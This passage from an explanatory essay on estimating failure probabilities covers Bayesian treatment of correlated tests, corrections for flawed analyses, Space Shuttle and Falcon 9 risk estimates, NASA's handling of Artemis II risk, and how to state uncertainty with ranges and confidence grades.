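The calculation above assumes that the uses are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this too. In one example, she gives a 5% probability to positive correlation, where successes and failures cluster, and 5% to negative correlation, where they tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, her conservative confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

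A simpler example shows the reason for the fall. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that some software fails on 1 demand in 100,000 and that its tests are independent. She gives the other 5% to a worse possibility, that the software fails on 1 demand in 5,000 and the tests are so alike that it passes either all of them or none. If the worse possibility is true, the software has a 99.98% chance of passing the whole series, however long it is. If the better one is true, it has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and only a 0.005% chance of passing a million. Her confidence in the better possibility therefore drops to 87% after 100,000 successes and to below 0.1% after a million. A million successes in a row are very unlikely at the failure rate she believed in, and the only other explanation she has allowed for is that the tests are useless.

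Tests can be useless if every one is too easy or if the program that marks the answers misses failures. Negative correlation between test outcomes hardly affects the result, because a long run of successes is evidence that outcomes don't alternate.

The problem is much smaller for software that might have no faults at all, because perfection would also explain a record without failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a formula for this case. If the assessor starts with a 70% probability of perfection and a 5% probability of positive correlation, her confidence levels off at about 93%. Salako and Zhao also found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against the idea that every test gives the same result. After a very long run without failures,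 planting known faults to see whether the tests catch them may therefore be more useful than running more tests.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (November 2025), Salako and Muhammad extended the method to the chance of getting through a given number of future demands, with or without past failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and gives each range a probability. One target was a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. With a complete uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor states only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, it takes between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges divide. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 with the complete prior and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the three ranges. For some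 starting beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure would be enough.

The tenfold difference arises partly because the uniform prior is pessimistic, giving a 99.99% probability that the failure probability is above 1 in 10,000. An assessor who starts out 80% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 100,000 could meet the same target, just as conservatively, after fewer than 500 failure-free demands. Salako and Muhammad also stress that the worst prior depends on the claim, so the worst prior for one claim may not be conservative for another.

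### Where the doubt and the worst case come from

Choosing 99% confidence instead of 90% changes the limit tenfold, so critics can fairly ask how anybody knows which figure is right. Bishop and colleagues reply that companies and regulators should study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. They cite Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX, and the Space Shuttle is another case of missed risks. Strigini (2023) suggested in a talk that the amount of doubt should depend on the kind of system and the kind of claim. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong".

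A track record can justify only modest confidence. By the rule given earlier for developers' past successes, if none of 100 comparable claims has turned out wrong, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1 in 102. Reaching 99.91% confidence would take about 1,100 claims without an error. The record also makes the claims look more accurate than they are, since a system with a failure rate a thousand times its claimed 1 in a billion might be retired before it ever failed.

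The record of past claims is more useful for estimating the worst case. Bishop and colleagues observe that wrong claims usually do not seem to be very dangerously wrong. This is plausible for systems that have been through extensive trials, which would probably have exposed a failure probability of 1 in 10. It is less plausible for a system whose dangerous conditions cannot be reproduced in a trial.

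### Does the correction prove too much?

A flaw in the analysis could also mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues answer that when the calculated figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This is right for many hazards, but it depends on what someone would believe without the argument. The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a lottery that somebody may have rigged. There is no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's tiny chance of winning needs no upward correction. P(X | not A) should therefore be based on all the other evidence, which includes several meltdowns for reactors and no known case of the feared event for colliders.

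The correction changes a decision only when one option is more dangerous than the other if the analysis is wrong, and when the stakes are high enough for a tiny probability to matter. This answers the worry that the correction makes every small risk look large. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. An extra 1 in a million chance of a house fire does not justify a second study, because the stakes are too low.

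A sound calculation of 1 in a billion is useful even if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater. It lets the assessor stop worrying about the ordinary causes of failure, and it shows that nearly all the remaining risk lies in the assumptions. "Meaningless" is therefore too strong a word for such a prediction, though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes the physicist Lisa Randall using it in a different context.

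The correction could itself be mistaken, and so could a correction to the correction. Ord and colleagues tested a very pessimistic case, with a 90% chance that their own argument is wrong and that readers should take the calculated 1 in a billion at face value. The result is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 1 in 10 million, which is ten times lower than their corrected figure but still a hundred times higher than the original. In the engineering version, the corrections can stop because no failure probability can exceed 1. An assessor who cannot defend a lower limit can assume certain failure and accept a much higher overall failure estimate.

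### Arguments with independent legs

Developers can reduce doubt about the analysis by supporting a claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. If each leg has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But legs can share a hidden flaw. If a tenth of the flaws in each leg also affect the other, the chance rises to about 1 in 925.

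Ord and colleagues praise the black hole analysis by Giddings and Mangano for using a series of arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail. The first is that black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have exposed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But the same two physicists wrote all the arguments, so one blind spot could affect them all. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

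Bloomfield and colleagues note that engineers add argument legs informally, with no guidance on how much confidence each one adds. The formula of Bishop and colleagues can be extended to a chain of fallback claims, which allows a rough calculation. Take the system with 99% confidence in 1 in a billion and a worst case of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a separate argument gives 95% confidence that, even if the main claim is wrong, the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The limit on the probability of failure at the next use then falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1.7 million, a factor of 17, even though the fallback claim is ten thousand times weaker than the main one. The 95% has to be the assessor's confidence supposing the main argument has failed, so any assumption that the two arguments share will lower it.

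## What happened to the figures for rockets and crewed spacecraft

Checking old estimates makes it easier to judge how much to allow for a mistaken analysis. NASA did this for the Space Shuttle, which flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost its crew twice. Analysts estimated the risk of losing a crew in the programme's early years and were still revising the estimate near its end.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

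Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, after hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of the solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

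Feynman compared these figures with the record of other rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Some of those rockets were new designs with faults that engineers later fixed, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the risk below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable with the technology of the time.

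The Shuttle's flight record before Challenger was too short to show whether the engineers or the managers were right. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew, and the chance of that was 79% by the engineers' figure and nearly 100% by the managers'. Feynman looked instead at what had gone wrong on those flights. A vehicle that fails once in 100,000 flights should hardly ever come close to failing, but Shuttles had returned with eroded seals, and inspectors had found cracks in engine turbine blades.

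In a test, a seal failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion found after one flight. NASA took this to mean a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they did not understand the joint. He compared flying again because the last flight had survived to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

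The accident was much stronger evidence than the 24 successful flights before it. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 in 4,000 under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 22% under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and had given the remaining 1% to the engineers', should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure after the accident.

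### Later assessments and the recalculation

NASA turned to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method used for nuclear plants. By 2011 its Shuttle model included what engineers had learned from 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used that model to calculate the risk at important points in the programme, including dangers that nobody had properly understood at the time. The calculated risk was 1 in 12 for the first flight, stayed close to 1 in 10 until Challenger, and had fallen by almost a factor of ten by the end of the programme.

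Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, set these results beside the earlier estimates. They also fitted a smooth curve to the recalculated risks, which gives approximate values for the 1990s:

| Assessment | Stated risk per flight | Recalculated risk at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, early in the programme | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
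| Weatherwax, early in the programme | 1 in 35 | 1 in 12 to 1 in 10 |
| Limited assessment, mid-1990s | 1 in 131 | about 1 in 27 |
| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | about 1 in 39 |

(The chart in Benjamin and colleagues' paper dates the third assessment to 1985, probably a misprint for 1995.)

The Wiggins range spans a factor of ten, but even its pessimistic end was about 80 times too low. The two assessments from the 1990s were about five and six times too low, even though the people who made them knew about the Challenger accident.

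Two later versions of the full model included intervals. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gave a mean of 1 in 85, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 123 and 1 in 59. The version presented in 2006 had a mean of 1 in 67 and a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 45. The improvement came mainly from changes NASA made after it lost Columbia in 2003.

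Hamlin and colleagues found that the estimate of 1 in 85 agreed well with the flight record, which by then was 2 losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This is a weak test because, with only two losses, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18, which includes almost any serious estimate. The analysts also knew about both accidents when they built the model, and both happened before the improvements reflected in the estimate.

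Each of their intervals spans a factor of about two, which looks narrow given the errors of the 1990s. After Columbia, engineers re-examined the wing and found it easier to damage than they had thought. That finding alone would have roughly doubled the calculated risk from micrometeoroids and orbital debris, one of the two largest risks in the model. NASA offset the increase by inspecting the Shuttle in orbit and preparing to repair it or rescue the crew.

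The recalculated risks are estimates too, although Benjamin and colleagues call them the "actual risk". Their fitted curve starts at 13% per flight and halves about every 40 flights, which implies six or seven losses over 135 flights. The Shuttle had two, and if the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer would be about 4%. Either NASA was lucky or the recalculation makes the early flights look more dangerous than they were. The simple count over the whole programme, 2 losses in 135 flights or about 1 in 68, is less harsh on the earlier estimates. Compared with that count, the two assessments from the 1990s were too low by factors of about 2 and 3.5, and the pessimistic end of the Wiggins range by a factor of 15.

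### Why the early figures were too low

The two accidents had revealed the dangers of booster failure and of debris hitting the Shuttle during launch. To see how much the earlier lack of this knowledge mattered, Benjamin replaced the early values for these two risks in the model with their much lower modern values. The risk for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. A thorough assessment in 1981 would have found roughly the same risk if analysts had understood everything except what destroyed Challenger and Columbia.

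The estimated risk from known dangers alone was therefore about 2,400 times higher than the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The managers did not have 30 years of flight data, but most of their error did not come from unforeseeable accidents.

Benjamin and colleagues call the two accident causes "underappreciated" rather than unknown. In both accidents, one part of the vehicle damaged another through an interaction the designers had not intended. Gas from a booster joint struck the fuel tank in one, and foam from the fuel tank struck the wing in the other. Tests of separate parts rarely reveal such interactions. Tests of the whole vehicle can, but they cost too much to run often enough to demonstrate a low probability of failure.

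Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to the neglect of human causes. They drew on more than 50 case studies of failures in rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and found that human error, which component failure rates leave out, was a far more common root cause than faulty parts. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one. The people who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice the error, the testers used default values instead of the flight values, and launch staff saw something odd but did not follow it up.

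Williams and colleagues propose scoring a new programme on such causes. In a trial on one rocket and upper stage, their method gave a failure probability of 4.46%, compared with an actual rate of 6.67%. The two figures were close, but the scores for individual causes were often wrong, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, so experience did not steadily reduce it either. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40%. In 1998 it rose by about 80%, after a workplace-safety directive led NASA to stop using Freon when applying foam to the fuel tank and far more debris began to hit the Shuttle. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%. A run of successful flights between two steps would have looked like growing reliability even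 if the risk was not falling.

### An allowance for what the analysts missed

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to correct a calculated risk for the dangers it left out before an accident revealed them. They compared the total risk at a given time with the risk from the dangers that analysts understood then. For the Shuttle, the total was about 5 times as high before the 25th flight and about 3 times as high before the 87th.

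Failure counts were available for uncrewed rockets, since launch vehicles worldwide failed 390 times in 4,378 attempts between 1957 and 1999. The ratio at the start of a programme was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas. It was close to 1 for Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches.

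Benjamin and colleagues turned these results into guidelines for new vehicles. The allowance is the extra risk as a multiple of the calculated risk, so a total of five times the calculated figure means an allowance of 4:

total risk = calculated risk × (1 + allowance).

| Kind of programme | Allowance | Total risk if the calculated risk is 1 in 1,000 | Calculated risk needed for a total of 1 in 270 |
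|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 270 |
| Proven technology, little time pressure, safety first (Delta) | 1 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 540 |
| Moderate time pressure, cost as important as safety (Atlas) | 2 | 1 in 333 | 1 in 810 |
| New technology and significant time pressure (Shuttle) | 4 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Extreme time pressure, safety a low priority (Soyuz) | up to 9 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,700 |

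The last column applies the guidelines to NASA's limit of 1 in 270 for commercial crew craft. A company developing a new kind of spacecraft in a hurry would have to calculate a risk of 1 in 1,350 before anyone could reasonably believe that the total risk was within the limit.

They chose a multiple instead of a fixed amount because a repair often guards against more than one danger. For example, the inspections that NASA introduced to look for foam damage also find damage from micrometeoroids. They accept that a multiple doesn't work for a repair aimed at only one fault.

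The allowance is better than none, but it has little evidence behind it. Each row of the guidelines depends mainly on one rocket, and somebody has to judge which row a new programme belongs in. Managers are unlikely to admit that safety is a low priority. The allowance also assumes that the original calculation was thorough. Multiplying the Wiggins range by ten gives 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, still far below the recalculated 1 in 12.

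The allowance is also a problem for very low figures. An allowance of 4 turns a calculated 1 in 10 million into 1 in 2 million, but the chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake is much higher than either. The formula that adds a separate term for an unsound analysis is safer for such figures.

### Falcon 9 after 19 flights

Analysts can also estimate a rocket's risk from its flights alone, allowing for improvement as engineers fix faults. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, tried this when the Falcon 9 had flown 18 times successfully and then failed on its 19th flight. They assumed that the chance of failure on flight T is

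α × T^(−β),

where α is the chance of failure on the first flight and β measures how fast the rocket improves. If β is 0.45, the risk falls by about 27% each time the flight number doubles. Everett and Dezfuli gave every value of α equal weight beforehand. For β they used a distribution that peaked at 0.45, because the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV had given values between 0.41 and 0.50. They also allowed β to be negative, which would mean that the rocket was getting worse.

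The model gave the next flight a 6.2% chance of failure, with a 90% credible interval from 0.9% to 16.1%. A uniform prior with no allowance for improvement would have given 9.5%, so the lower figure depends heavily on the records of other rockets. The Falcon 9's only failure came at the end of its record, which taken alone best fitted a rocket that was getting slightly less reliable, but Everett and Dezfuli attributed that to chance. They noted that SpaceX had traced the failure to a strut that seemed to have broken at about a fifth of its certified load, and had stopped using that kind of strut.

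The crew can survive a failed launch if the capsule escapes. With an escape system that works 80% to 90% of the time, the estimated chance of losing a crew during launch on the next flight was between 1 in 160 and 1 in 81. NASA's limit was 1 in 1,000. To meet that limit with an escape system that works 85% of the time, the rocket would have to succeed on at least 99.3% of launches. Everett and Dezfuli put the chance that the rocket was this reliable at 3% for the next flight and 6% for the 40th. Even with no more failures, the mean estimate of its success rate would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

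These results do not mean that SpaceX would have failed NASA's requirement, because NASA uses a PRA to check compliance. Everett and Dezfuli say in a footnote that a risk calculated this way "counts as scant evidence" of the actual risk. (Dezfuli worked at NASA headquarters, but the paper does not give NASA's official position.) A rocket could therefore meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 according to its PRA while its flight record supported only about 1 in 100.

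The growth model has its own weakness: it assumes steady improvement. Hamlin's steps are a reason not to rely on that assumption. The model would also have been too optimistic at times during the Falcon 9's first flights. By the eighth flight, its reliability estimate would have been higher than the record through flight 19 later justified.

### Artemis II flies without a number

By 2026 NASA had good reasons to distrust a calculated loss-of-crew figure. At the March briefing before Artemis II, John Honeycutt acknowledged NASA had worked on such assessments, but neither he nor Lori Glaze, who ran the agency's exploration programme, would give a result. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," Glaze said, according to Wattles.

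Honeycutt gave several reasons. The rocket had flown only once, so there was little data, and he said that such figures usually involve guesswork. According to Scientific American, he and Glaze also stressed that the mission would do something new, which brought unknown risks. According to rough notes of his answer on the space blog Behind the Black, he added that people who rely on such numbers can fool themselves about which risk is the biggest. He said the Shuttle's figure had been 1 in 130 before it improved.

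The blog remarks that this figure is off. The figure nearly matches the mid-1990s assessment, which was about five times too low by the later recalculation, so it supports Honeycutt's caution more strongly than he may have realised. But all of these reasons are better grounds for giving a wide range, as he did, than for withholding an assessment that NASA had already made. The last one also conflicts with Hamlin's view that a comprehensive PRA is an effective tool for quantifying the main risks. It is effective for the dangers included in the model, but the Shuttle's worst dangers were missing or underestimated until after the accidents.

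NASA put the risk of losing the Orion capsule on Artemis I at 1 in 125. Adding the Shuttle's allowance for missing dangers, 4 times the calculated risk, raises that to 1 in 25, and an allowance of 9 times raises it to about 1 in 12. These figures are rough, nobody at NASA endorsed them, and the Shuttle and Artemis I missions were different. Still, a cautious reader of NASA's own research could have arrived at a risk several times higher than the last published one.

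The most important dispute was about the heat shield, which protects the capsule during re-entry. After Artemis I, NASA's inspector general reported that material had worn away from the shield unexpectedly in more than 100 places (NASA OIG, 2024). The flight also revealed problems with separation bolts and the power supply. NASA investigated the wear, concluded that it had found the cause, and chose to fly a nearly identical shield on a different re-entry path.

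Wattles (2026) reported in *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* that Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, called the plan "crazy" and said NASA could have solved the problem long before. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had served on the independent team that reviewed the investigation, agreed that NASA would not want to give its astronauts this shield but believed the agency understood it. NASA answered that changing how it made the shield would have introduced new uncertainties.

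Camarda and NASA disagreed mainly about whether NASA's explanation of the damage was right. At the readiness review, Honeycutt gave people time to raise objections, and nobody did. Their silence is some evidence that the engineers believed their analysis, but it doesn't independently confirm it. To answer Camarda with a number, NASA would have had to estimate the chance that its explanation was wrong and the chance of losing the crew if it was.

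### Thresholds mistaken for estimates

With no official figure for Artemis II, some reporters turned to the inspector general's report on the Moon landers, published the same week. As Spaceflight Now explains, the report's limits of 1 in 40 for lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission apply to the first two landings, and Artemis II was not going to land.

As the first section described, one article presented these thresholds as estimates. A Romanian article based on it, TechRider.ro's *De ce nu vorbește NASA despre riscurile Artemis 2?*, repeated the mistake. It stated that the inspector general had found a risk of about 1 in 30 and that Honeycutt's estimates were in line with that figure. Readers would have thought that two independent assessments agreed, but one was an official's rough range and the other was a limit for a different mission.

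Subtracting the lunar limit from the overall one leaves about 1 in 120 for launch, the journey and the return, which are the parts most like Artemis II. That figure is close to the 1 in 125 for Artemis I, but it is still a tolerance, not an estimate. The inspector general's own findings about the landers were qualitative. The summary in NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* lists gaps in testing and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident, and warns that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon.

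### What one earlier flight proves

Honeycutt was right that one flight is very little data. If someone knew only that Artemis's first flight had succeeded, a uniform prior would give the second a (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 1 in 3, chance of failing. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%, because a system that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first flight. Any lower figure has to come from other rockets, tests of parts or a model.

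A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a success. Artemis I returned its capsule but carried no crew. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* lists problems the flight exposed with the heat shield, batteries and life support. Engineers learned far more from these problems than from the capsule's return.

Artemis II returned its four astronauts safely in April 2026. With a uniform prior, the chance of failure on the next flight is now 1 in 4, with an upper bound of 78%. The crew's survival does little to settle the argument about the heat shield. Someone who gave equal weight to a 10% and a 1% chance of losing the crew should now be 52% sure of the lower figure, up from 50%. The condition of the shield is better evidence, and NASA (2026) reported in October that further analysis confirmed the shield had performed as expected. If it had come back as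 badly worn as the first one, Camarda would have had a strong case even though the crew survived.

Close calls deserve the same attention. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) describes a warning of a possible cabin leak that reached the crew 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. The astronaut Victor Glover recalled that the warning could have changed everything if it had come five minutes later. By Feynman's reasoning, a real leak would be evidence against a very low estimate of the risk, even though the crew landed safely. A false alarm would instead be evidence about the warning system.

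## Writing the statement: a number, a range, a bound or words

NASA gave no single figure for the risk of Artemis II, but engineers who do publish one can write it in several forms, each making a different claim. In the earlier example of the new rocket before its first flight, its engineers put the chance of a hidden fault at 10%, and a second team might put it anywhere from 3% to 30%.

| Form | For the new rocket | What the writer has to defend |
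|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 1 in 100 on the next flight | The average of a distribution that readers can't see |
| Mean with a credible interval | 1 in 100, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 1 in 10 | The distribution, including its upper end |
| Upper confidence bound | No limit below 100%, because it has never flown | That the flights counted were independent and alike |
| Interval with no distribution inside | Between 1 in 333 and 1 in 33 | That no reasonable estimate lies outside it |
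| Number with a verbal grade | 1 in 100 (low confidence) | The number, and a judgement of the evidence behind it |

The mean is enough for a single flight, and the NRC compares means with its guidelines. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to show the whole curve, which a mean with a credible interval briefly summarizes. But the new rocket's interval needs an extra sentence saying that only its two endpoints are possible values.

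An upper confidence bound suits a company whose regulator won't accept the company's prior beliefs, but readers may mistake the bound for an estimate. After 20 successful flights of the new rocket, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per flight would be 13.9%, about 100 times the engineers' figure of 1 in 750.

Philosophers call an interval with no distribution inside it an imprecise probability. The writer treats every value in the interval as permissible and doesn't claim that the middle is more likely than the ends. A probability box bounds a whole distribution in the same way, with a highest and a lowest curve. For the new rocket, a box could show a chance of between 3% and 30% that the failure probability is 1 in 10. Ferson's confidence box is a type of probability box.

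### The case against precise weights

Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, objects to putting a precise distribution over an unknown frequency. His main example is earthquake risk. Analysts collect several models, ask a panel of experts how much weight each one deserves, and average the results using those weights. Records of strong earthquakes often go back only a few centuries, so the experts have little to judge the models by. His argument has three premises:

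- Experts with little data cannot justify a precise probability for a rare event.
- Weights are probabilities too, and the experts have only the same data to support them.
- Experts should not state figures more precisely than their evidence justifies.

Zanetti concludes that experts should give ranges and rank them by confidence. He builds on work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Hill (2018) defends the approach as a guide to rational belief and decision, and argues that it compares particularly well with other non-Bayesian theories.

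Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, use an example from Karl Popper to show what is wrong with precision when data are scarce. One coin is completely unfamiliar, and another has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. A Bayesian can give both coins a 50% chance of heads, and then has no reason to bet on one rather than the other. Bradley and colleagues think it natural to prefer the tested coin. A Bayesian can answer that the coins have very different second-order distributions, which matter for repeated bets and for learning, as they did for the two rockets. The two sides then really disagree only about a single bet with nothing more to learn.

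The premise about weights is harder to answer. Zanetti quotes a question from Bradley, Helgeson and Hill about a person who struggles to form precise probabilities: "why would he have any less trouble forming precise second-order confidence weights?" Sometimes the weights can be justified by evidence of their own. For example, engineers may know how many earlier rocket designs turned out to have serious hidden faults, even though nobody has flown the new one. When no such record exists, the weights are as hard to justify as the original figure.

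Zanetti also responds to two defences of precise weights. To the defence that weights describe what the experts believe, which can be precise even if the data are scarce, he replies that the question is whether the evidence allows such precise beliefs. To the defence that analysts can turn the experts' rough opinions into numbers, he replies that the conversion is partly arbitrary and can push the result up or down. If the new rocket's engineers had only called a fault "unlikely", one analyst might write 10% and another 30%, and the risk for the next flight would be 1 in 100 or 1 in 33.

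Bayesians mostly reject the premise that precision should match the evidence, because people still need a number to make a decision. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, tells climate policymakers to stick to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". Suppose, as before, that a successful flight earns $1 million and a failed one loses $50 million. Flying pays on average only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 51. An operator who cares only about the average result and decides to fly is treating the risk as lower than that, even if no engineer has written down a figure.

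Zanetti's worked example is less persuasive than his argument. A new Italian earthquake assessment combined 11 models. Their estimates for magnitude 4.5 earthquakes ranged from about 3 to about 17 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The two models that the experts scored highest gave about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti would report confidence in values near either of these and leave out the values between them. But a second-order distribution can also have two peaks, as the new rocket's does, so the example counts only against publishing just an average or a smooth curve. It also concerns earthquakes that happen several times a year, which are not rare events.

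### Deciding with a range

If the new rocket's risk is between 0.3% and 3%, the operator's average result per flight is between a profit of $847,000 and a loss of $530,000. The range alone isn't enough to decide whether to fly. Bradley and colleagues describe a rule called maximin expected utility, which picks the option whose worst average result is best. Under this rule the operator doesn't fly, while a Bayesian whose mean estimate of the risk is 1 in 100 does.

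Bradley and colleagues consider maximin arguably too cautious because it uses only the worst end of the range. It can even lead to the more dangerous option. Suppose the alternative is an old rocket that fails on 1 flight in 50, a figure everybody trusts. Under maximin, the operator chooses the old rocket because its 2% risk is lower than the new rocket's worst-case 3%, although the new rocket's mean risk is half the old one's. A softer rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. With these figures, the operator flies as long as the worst result gets less than about 61% of the weight, but somebody has to choose the weight.

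Hill's approach uses several ranges, one inside another. The engineers might have medium confidence that the chance of a fault is between 7% and 15%, and high confidence that it is between 3% and 30%. The worst average result is a profit of $235,000 with the narrower range and a loss of $530,000 with the wider one. The operator should require more confidence when more is at stake. According to Zanetti, Hill compares this to using a 90% confidence interval for minor decisions and a 99% interval for major ones.

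A Bayesian will object that demanding a wider range because the loss is large counts the stakes twice, since the $50 million loss is already in the calculation. Bradley and colleagues would answer that policymakers can reasonably refuse to stake a great deal on guesses. Both positions are defensible, but the first accounts for the stakes only in the loss, while the second also lets them widen the range. Publishing the mean and the range separately lets readers choose how cautious to be. If the writer raises the figure to be safe, readers lose that choice and may add a second margin on top.

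### Grading the evidence in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that summarises climate research, uses two scales. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, such as 0–33% for "unlikely" and 0–10% for "very unlikely". Its confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and describe how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its fifth assessment report, the panel wrote that a doubling of carbon dioxide was "very unlikely" to warm the planet by more than 6 °C in the long run, and marked this as "medium confidence".

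Readers can learn something from the grade that they can't from the range. *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) points out that the panel's likely range for this warming was 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1990, 1995 and 2001, and again in the fifth report in 2013. The research behind it grew a great deal over that period.

Readers can easily misunderstand how the two scales fit together. The panel also had high confidence that the warming was "likely" (at least 66%) to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. That leaves at most 34% for warming outside that range, so the panel must also have had high confidence that warming above 6 °C was roughly "unlikely". Yet it had only medium confidence in its statement about warming above 6 °C. Helgeson and colleagues resolve this by attaching the confidence grade to the probability range instead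 of the outcome. The panel can then have medium confidence that the chance is below 10% and high confidence that it is below 33%, because experts can always raise their confidence by widening the range.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of this proposal, finds two sensible readings of what the two scales would measure. On the first, the likelihood is an estimate of an objective chance, and the confidence is the experts' probability that the estimate is right. The critique holds that this doesn't suit climate science, where the published curves mostly express a lack of knowledge. On the second, the likelihood is itself a degree of belief, and there is no principled way to sort the permissible beliefs into "medium" and "high" grades. The argument continued in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, where Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied to a comment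 that had recommended against adopting their proposal.

A statement of confidence in a probability can be read as a second-order probability, the chance that the first probability lies in the stated range. This reading fails for the climate but works well for rockets and standby generators, whose failure probabilities are long-run frequencies. On this reading, "medium confidence that it fails on less than 1 flight in 50" omits the second-order number, so an engineer who means 70% should write 70%. Verbal grades are more useful when the figure is a degree of belief about something that can happen only once, but readers still need to know what evidence the grade describes.

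### Do error bars need error bars?

If a failure probability needs a distribution, a critic can ask why the distribution doesn't need one too, and so on without end. For the new rocket, the arithmetic stops this quickly. Suppose the engineers admit that their 10% for the hidden fault could equally well be 5% or 15%. The chance of at least one failure in fifty flights is then either 5.0% or 14.9%, and the average of the two is the same 9.9% as before. In general, the chance of any result is

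w × (chance with the fault) + (1 − w) × (chance without it),

where w is the probability of the fault. Because w is never multiplied by itself, only its average matters. The failure probability is different, because fifty flights multiply it by itself many times.

Doubt about w does matter if w applies to more than one thing. Suppose the same team designs ten different rockets, each with the same chance of a hidden fault. If that chance is known to be 10%, the probability that at least three of the ten have faults is 7.0%. If it is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the probability is 9.6%. Error bars are therefore worth adding to any quantity that several uses, units or designs share.

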